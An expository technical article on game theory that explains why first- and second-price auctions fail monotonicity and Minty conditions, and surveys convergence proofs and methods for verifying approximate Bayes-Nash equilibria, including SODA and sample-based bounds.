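Roy Radner proved uniqueness in 1962 for teams, in which all players have the same payoff. Ui's theorem also covers games where one player affects another more strongly than the reverse. It implies that, under a condition on the network, a known linear equilibrium in a model of communication on networks is the only one.

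### The variational inequality of an auction

Ui's theorem doesn't apply to standard auctions because a small change in a bid can make the payoff jump. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. If a rival bids 0.5, a bidder with value 0.8 who raises their bid from 0.49 to 0.51 increases their payoff from 0 to 0.29.

Averaging over the rival's possible values can smooth out the jump. Take two bidders whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If the rival uses an increasing bid function β, a bid of b beats every rival whose value is below β⁻¹(b). A bidder with value x therefore expects to earn (x − b)β⁻¹(b). Differentiating with respect to b, setting b = β(x) and reversing the sign gives

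F(β)(x) = x − (x − β(x))/β′(x).

The first term is the cost of paying more whenever the bidder wins. The second is the benefit of winning more often, which is large where β is flat, because a small increase in the bid then beats many more rivals.

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the rival's bid, so a higher bid does not raise the price of an auction the bidder would have won anyway. Only the second term remains:

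F(β)(x) = −(x − β(x))/β′(x).

*Beyond Monotonicity* (Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues, 2025) studies these operators when both bidders use the same bid function β. It requires β(0) = 0, bids between 0 and 1, and a slope of at least some δ > 0, so that F is well defined. The inner product F(β)·(γ − β) is the integral of F(β)(x)(γ(x) − β(x)) over x from 0 to 1.

### Why the second-price auction is not monotone

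For a second-price auction, Bichler and colleagues compare β(x) = 0.61x with the function

- γ(x) = x for x up to 1/3,
- γ(x) = 0.09x + 91/300 for x between 1/3 and 2/3,
- γ(x) = 0.63x − 17/300 for larger x.

Integrating gives F(β)·(γ − β) ≈ 0.0004 and F(γ)·(γ − β) ≈ −0.0004. The product (F(γ) − F(β))·(γ − β) is therefore about −0.0008, which rules out monotonicity. The signs of the two integrals also rule out pseudomonotonicity.

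The failure comes from the nearly flat middle section of γ. Bidders there bid less than their value and gain by bidding more. Because γ has a slope of only 0.09 in this section, the incentive to bid more is about eleven times as strong as it would be at a slope of 1. For values just above 1/3, this incentive also pushes bids further above 0.61x.

However, the incentive always points towards bidding one's true value, which is the equilibrium. Relative to β*(x) = x, the Minty product is

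F(β)·(β − β*) = ∫₀¹ (β(x) − x)²/β′(x) dx,

which is never negative. The truthful equilibrium is therefore a Minty solution, and some projection methods are sure to find it. Restricting both bidders to one function matters here, since second-price auctions also have asymmetric equilibria. For example, one bidder may always bid 1 while the other always bids 0.

### Why the first-price auction has no Minty solution

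The first-price auction has the symmetric equilibrium β*(x) = x/2, at which F is zero. Now let β have slope 0.8 for values up to 1/2 and 0.2 above that. A bidder with value 0.75 bids 0.45, which is more than the equilibrium bid of 0.375. But many rivals bid only slightly more than 0.45, so the bidder gains by raising the bid further.

Splitting the integral at x = 1/2 gives

F(β)·(β − β*) = 0.009375 − 0.01875 = −0.009375.

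The equilibrium therefore isn't a Minty solution. Since F(β*) = 0, the same number equals (F(β) − F(β*))·(β − β*), so the game isn't monotone either. No other bid function can be a Minty solution, because a Minty solution would have to be a symmetric equilibrium, and x/2 is the only one.

The violation also occurs arbitrarily close to the equilibrium. Bichler and colleagues keep β(x) = x/2 for most values and confine the steep and flat sections to a short interval of the highest values. The product stays negative however short the interval is, so starting an algorithm near the equilibrium isn't enough to restore the Minty condition.

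### What convergence would prove

Although these auctions aren't monotone, their variational inequalities have few solutions. If a bid function has a slope strictly above the minimum everywhere and stays within the other limits, small changes up and down are both feasible, so F must be zero at almost every value. For the first-price auction this means

β(x) + xβ′(x) = x.

The left side is the derivative of xβ(x), so xβ(x) = x²/2 and β(x) = x/2. With n bidders and other distributions, the same argument gives a bid equal to the expected highest rival value, given that it is below x. Bichler and colleagues prove that this is the only solution in the interior of their class, under mild conditions on the distribution. In the second-price auction, truthful bidding is the only solution.

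So if a gradient algorithm converges to a bid function in the interior of the class, the limit is the equilibrium, and no one needs to search for profitable deviations. The theorem doesn't rule out cycling, or convergence to a function that is flat somewhere. It also doesn't give an error bound for the bid function that a finite run produces.

### A convergence proof for piecewise linear bids

*The Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games*, by Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues, proves convergence for a small family of bid functions in a first-price auction with two bidders and uniform values. Both bidders use a function with slope b_1 for values up to 1/2 and slope b_2 above that, and follow the payoff gradient in continuous time. The equilibrium is (b_1, b_2) = (1/2, 1/2).

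The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere and falling along every path. Theirs is

h = 10(b_1 − 1/2)² + 26(b_2 − 1/2)².

The function β from the Minty counterexample has slopes (0.8, 0.2). The payoff gradient there is (0.15625, 0.125), so both slopes rise. The first moves away from 1/2 and the second moves towards it. The squared distance to the equilibrium initially grows, at the rate

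2[0.3·0.15625 − 0.3·0.125] = 0.01875.

But h gives more weight to the second slope, and it changes at the rate

20·0.3·0.15625 − 52·0.3·0.125 = −1.0125.

In effect, h replaces the Minty inequality with a weighted version that holds throughout the family.

Bichler and colleagues use an algebraic identity, like those that certify monotonicity, to prove that h always falls. They also check that the limits on the slopes do not interfere with this. Every path therefore converges to the equilibrium, whatever the starting slopes.

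A semidefinite solver found Lyapunov functions for three pieces in 0.11 seconds and for four pieces in 14.38 seconds, but these are numerical results rather than hand proofs. For up to sixteen pieces, the only evidence comes from simulations with 100 random starts for each size. In these, the distance to the equilibrium fell consistently, though slowly with many pieces. The hand proof does not extend to other distributions of values or to bidders who start with different functions.

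### Why the gap is not a safe check

For most auctions, then, someone who has computed bid functions must still check them. The gap bounds deviation gains only if payoffs are concave, and an auction payoff may not be concave in a player's own bid. Suppose the rival uses the function with slopes 0.8 and 0.2. A bidder with value 0.7 then has a local best bid at 0.35, which earns about 0.153. Bidding 0.5 always wins and earns 0.2, but a check of the payoff's slope at 0.35 would miss this because the slope there is zero.

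It also matters whether a bound limits the possible gain at every private value (an interim bound) or only the average gain over values (an ex ante bound). Suppose a first-price bidder follows the equilibrium function x/2 but bids zero whenever their value exceeds 0.99. The bidder gives up as much as 0.5 at those values, but only about 0.005 on average over all values, because values above 0.99 are rare.

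### Searching for a better bid

The direct check is to look for a profitable deviation. The gain from any deviation found is a lower bound on the largest possible gain. Suppose both bidders bid 0.6x. A search that tries 0.55x finds a gain of 0.0125 at x = 1, but the best reply, 0.5x, gains 0.0167. Pieroth and Sandholm (2024), in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions*, make this point about a 2020 method that trains a better reply by reinforcement learning. The method can show that bids are far from equilibrium, but its failure to find a profitable deviation doesn't prove that they are close.

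A restricted search can be even more misleading if the same restriction was used to compute the bids. For example, an algorithm that allows only bids of zero immediately finds an "equilibrium", because no other bids are available. Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues (2018) call this the false precision problem in *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification*. They therefore use a fast, restricted search to propose bid functions and then verify them against all possible bids.

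### From finitely many values to all of them

Bosshard and colleagues use convexity to obtain an upper bound on the gain at every value, although a computer can examine only finitely many. In a single-item auction with independent values, for example, a bidder's own value carries no information about rival bids. For a fixed bid, the chance of winning and the expected payment therefore do not depend on the bidder's value, so the expected payoff is linear in that value. The best possible payoff is the maximum of these linear functions over all bids, so it is convex. Between two neighbouring values that the computer examines, it lies on or below the straight line joining the best possible payoffs at those values.

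Suppose a bidder in a first-price auction bids 0.325 for every value x between 0.6 and 0.7, while the rival, whose value is uniform on [0, 1], bids half their value. The bid wins with probability 0.65, so the bidder's expected payoff is 0.65(x − 0.325). The best possible expected payoff is x²/2.

| Value x | Best payoff | Payoff from bidding 0.325 | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.17875 | 0.00125 |
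| 0.7 | 0.245 | 0.24375 | 0.00125 |

The possible gain is a convex function minus a linear one, so it is convex and is largest at one end of the interval. These two calculations therefore prove that the bidder can gain at most 0.00125 at any value in the interval.

With correlated values, the rival's likely bids change with the bidder's own value, so the payoff from a fixed bid need not be linear in that value. For such auctions, Bosshard and colleagues use a second procedure that only estimates the gain from deviating. In their experiments, the estimate and the upper bound got closer as computing time increased.

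They tested the algorithm on a standard auction with two goods and three bidders. Two "local" bidders each want one good, and a "global" bidder wants both. They then introduced a larger auction with eight goods and six bidders, and found accurate approximate equilibria in it under first-price payments and a payment rule widely used in practice.

The theorem requires the exact best payoff at each grid value. According to Pieroth and Sandholm, the implementation estimates payoffs by random sampling and looks for best replies with a local search, and the analysis does not account for the error from either step. If the search misses the best bid at a grid value, the computed "upper bound" can be too low. The computed bound is therefore partly a statistical estimate, even though the convexity argument behind it is a proof.

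### Upper bounds from samples

Pieroth and Sandholm include these errors in the bound. Their method needs only samples of bidders' values and bids. It computes the average payoff that each bid on a finite grid would have earned against the rivals' sampled bids, and compares the best of these averages with the payoff from the current strategy. It then adds an allowance for sampling error and for bids between the grid points.

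Because payoffs jump, even a fine grid could miss a very profitable bid. The allowance for this depends on how many jumps fall close together. Suppose a bid lies within w of a grid point and at most k of the N sampled payoff functions jump between the two. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, those k functions change the average payoff by at most k/N. The other functions add only a small change proportional to w.

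Bids must not bunch together if k is to stay small, so the theorem requires that they change neither too quickly nor too slowly with a bidder's value. For a first-price auction with independent values, the error shrinks roughly as 1/√N and the bound holds at every value. The bound is proven to hold with high probability over the draw of the samples.

When values are interdependent, each value implies a different distribution of rival bids, and samples almost never contain the same value twice. To get an ex ante bound, the method groups similar values and adds an error term for how much the distribution of rival bids varies within each group. The theory covers first-price auctions for one item or for bundles, and two common formats for selling several identical units.

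### Making the check exact by discretising

Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner (2023), in *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games*, replace the continuous auction with a finite one by putting values and bids on grids. In their method, Simultaneous Online Dual Averaging (SODA), a strategy is a table whose entry s_kl is the probability that a bidder has value x_k and bids b_l. The distribution of values fixes the total of each row, and the bidder chooses how to divide that total among the bids.

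If c_kl is the expected payoff from bid b_l at value x_k, given the rivals' strategies, then with independent values the bidder's expected payoff is

the sum over k and l of s_kl c_kl.

The bidder's payoff is linear in its own table, so the gap can be computed exactly, as in any finite game with mixed strategies. A checker finds the best reply by moving each row's probability to the bid with the highest payoff. With interdependent values, the coefficients change but the payoff remains linear. The gain is an average over values, so the check is ex ante.

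SODA computes a strategy by repeatedly shifting probability towards bids with higher payoffs. It stops when no bidder can raise their payoff by more than 0.01 per cent in the finite auction, or after 1,000 rounds.

No convergence theorem guarantees this outcome, since the finite auction isn't monotone and its equilibrium isn't a Minty solution. Bichler and colleagues show that the Minty condition fails using a collusive profile in which both first-price bidders bid a quarter of their value. Each earns 0.25 on average in the continuous auction. A bidder who switched alone to the equilibrium bid function would win more often but pay a higher price, and would earn only 0.229. Since payoffs are linear in the tables, the Minty product is the sum of the two bidders' payoff changes from switching alone, about −0.042 on a fine grid.

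### What the exact check implies for the real auction

An equilibrium on a grid might leave profitable bids between the grid points. For single-object auctions with smooth payment rules, Bichler and colleagues prove that restricting bids and values to a grid adds an error of at most a constant times the grid spacing. They do this by rounding the best reply in the continuous auction to the grid. If a bidder wants to win, they round the bid up, which never loses an auction that the original bid would have won and raises the payment only slightly. Rounding values also changes payoffs only slightly.

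For a first-price auction with risk-neutral bidders and K equally spaced values and bids between 0 and 1, the constants in the proof add up to an extra error of about 5.5/(K − 1). With the 64 points used in most of the experiments, this proven error is about 0.087, more than half of the 1/6 that a bidder earns on average in the two-bidder uniform equilibrium. Reducing it to 0.001 would take about 5,500 points each for values and bids.

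The reported losses are far smaller, but they are statistical estimates of a different quantity. Where an equilibrium of the continuous auction was already known, Bichler and colleagues estimated how much a bidder lost by using the computed strategy instead of the equilibrium strategy while its rivals played the equilibrium. They used about 4.2 million sampled sets of values and averaged the results over ten runs.

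| Auction | Estimated loss, as a share of equilibrium payoff | SODA running time |
|---|---|---|
| First-price, two risk-averse bidders | 0.1% | under 1 second |
| Two bidders with correlated values | 0.2% | 11–16 seconds |
| Two goods, two local bidders and one global bidder | 0–0.2% | 1–34 seconds |
| Second-price, three bidders, same unknown value | 0.3–0.7% | 10–16 minutes |
| Contract that may be split, uniform costs | 0.9% | 2–3 minutes |

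Ordinary projected gradient steps on the same grid took 7–9 seconds for the second-price auction, with a loss of 0.3 per cent. But in the split-contract auction with bell-shaped costs, SODA's estimated loss was −6.4 to −7.7 per cent. No strategy can earn more than an equilibrium strategy against rivals who play the equilibrium. The comparison strategy may therefore not have been an exact equilibrium of the sampled auction, and these losses shouldn't be read as bounds on deviation gains.

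In general, running time grows quickly with the number of bidders, because each gradient sums over every combination of one bidder's value and all bidders' bids. With three bidders and 64 grid points, that is about 17 million terms. If bidders are symmetric and their values independent, the calculation needs only the distribution of the highest rival bid, so adding bidders barely increases the running time.

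SODA also produced strategies for auctions with no known equilibrium. In the two-good auction with first-price payments, a variant of the algorithm met the 0.01 per cent test on the grid within 30 seconds. The theorem about grid spacing doesn't cover this auction because the auction sells more than one object. Pieroth and Sandholm's bound covers this format, but SODA's output as it stands doesn't meet the bound's conditions because it assigns the same grid bid to ranges of values.
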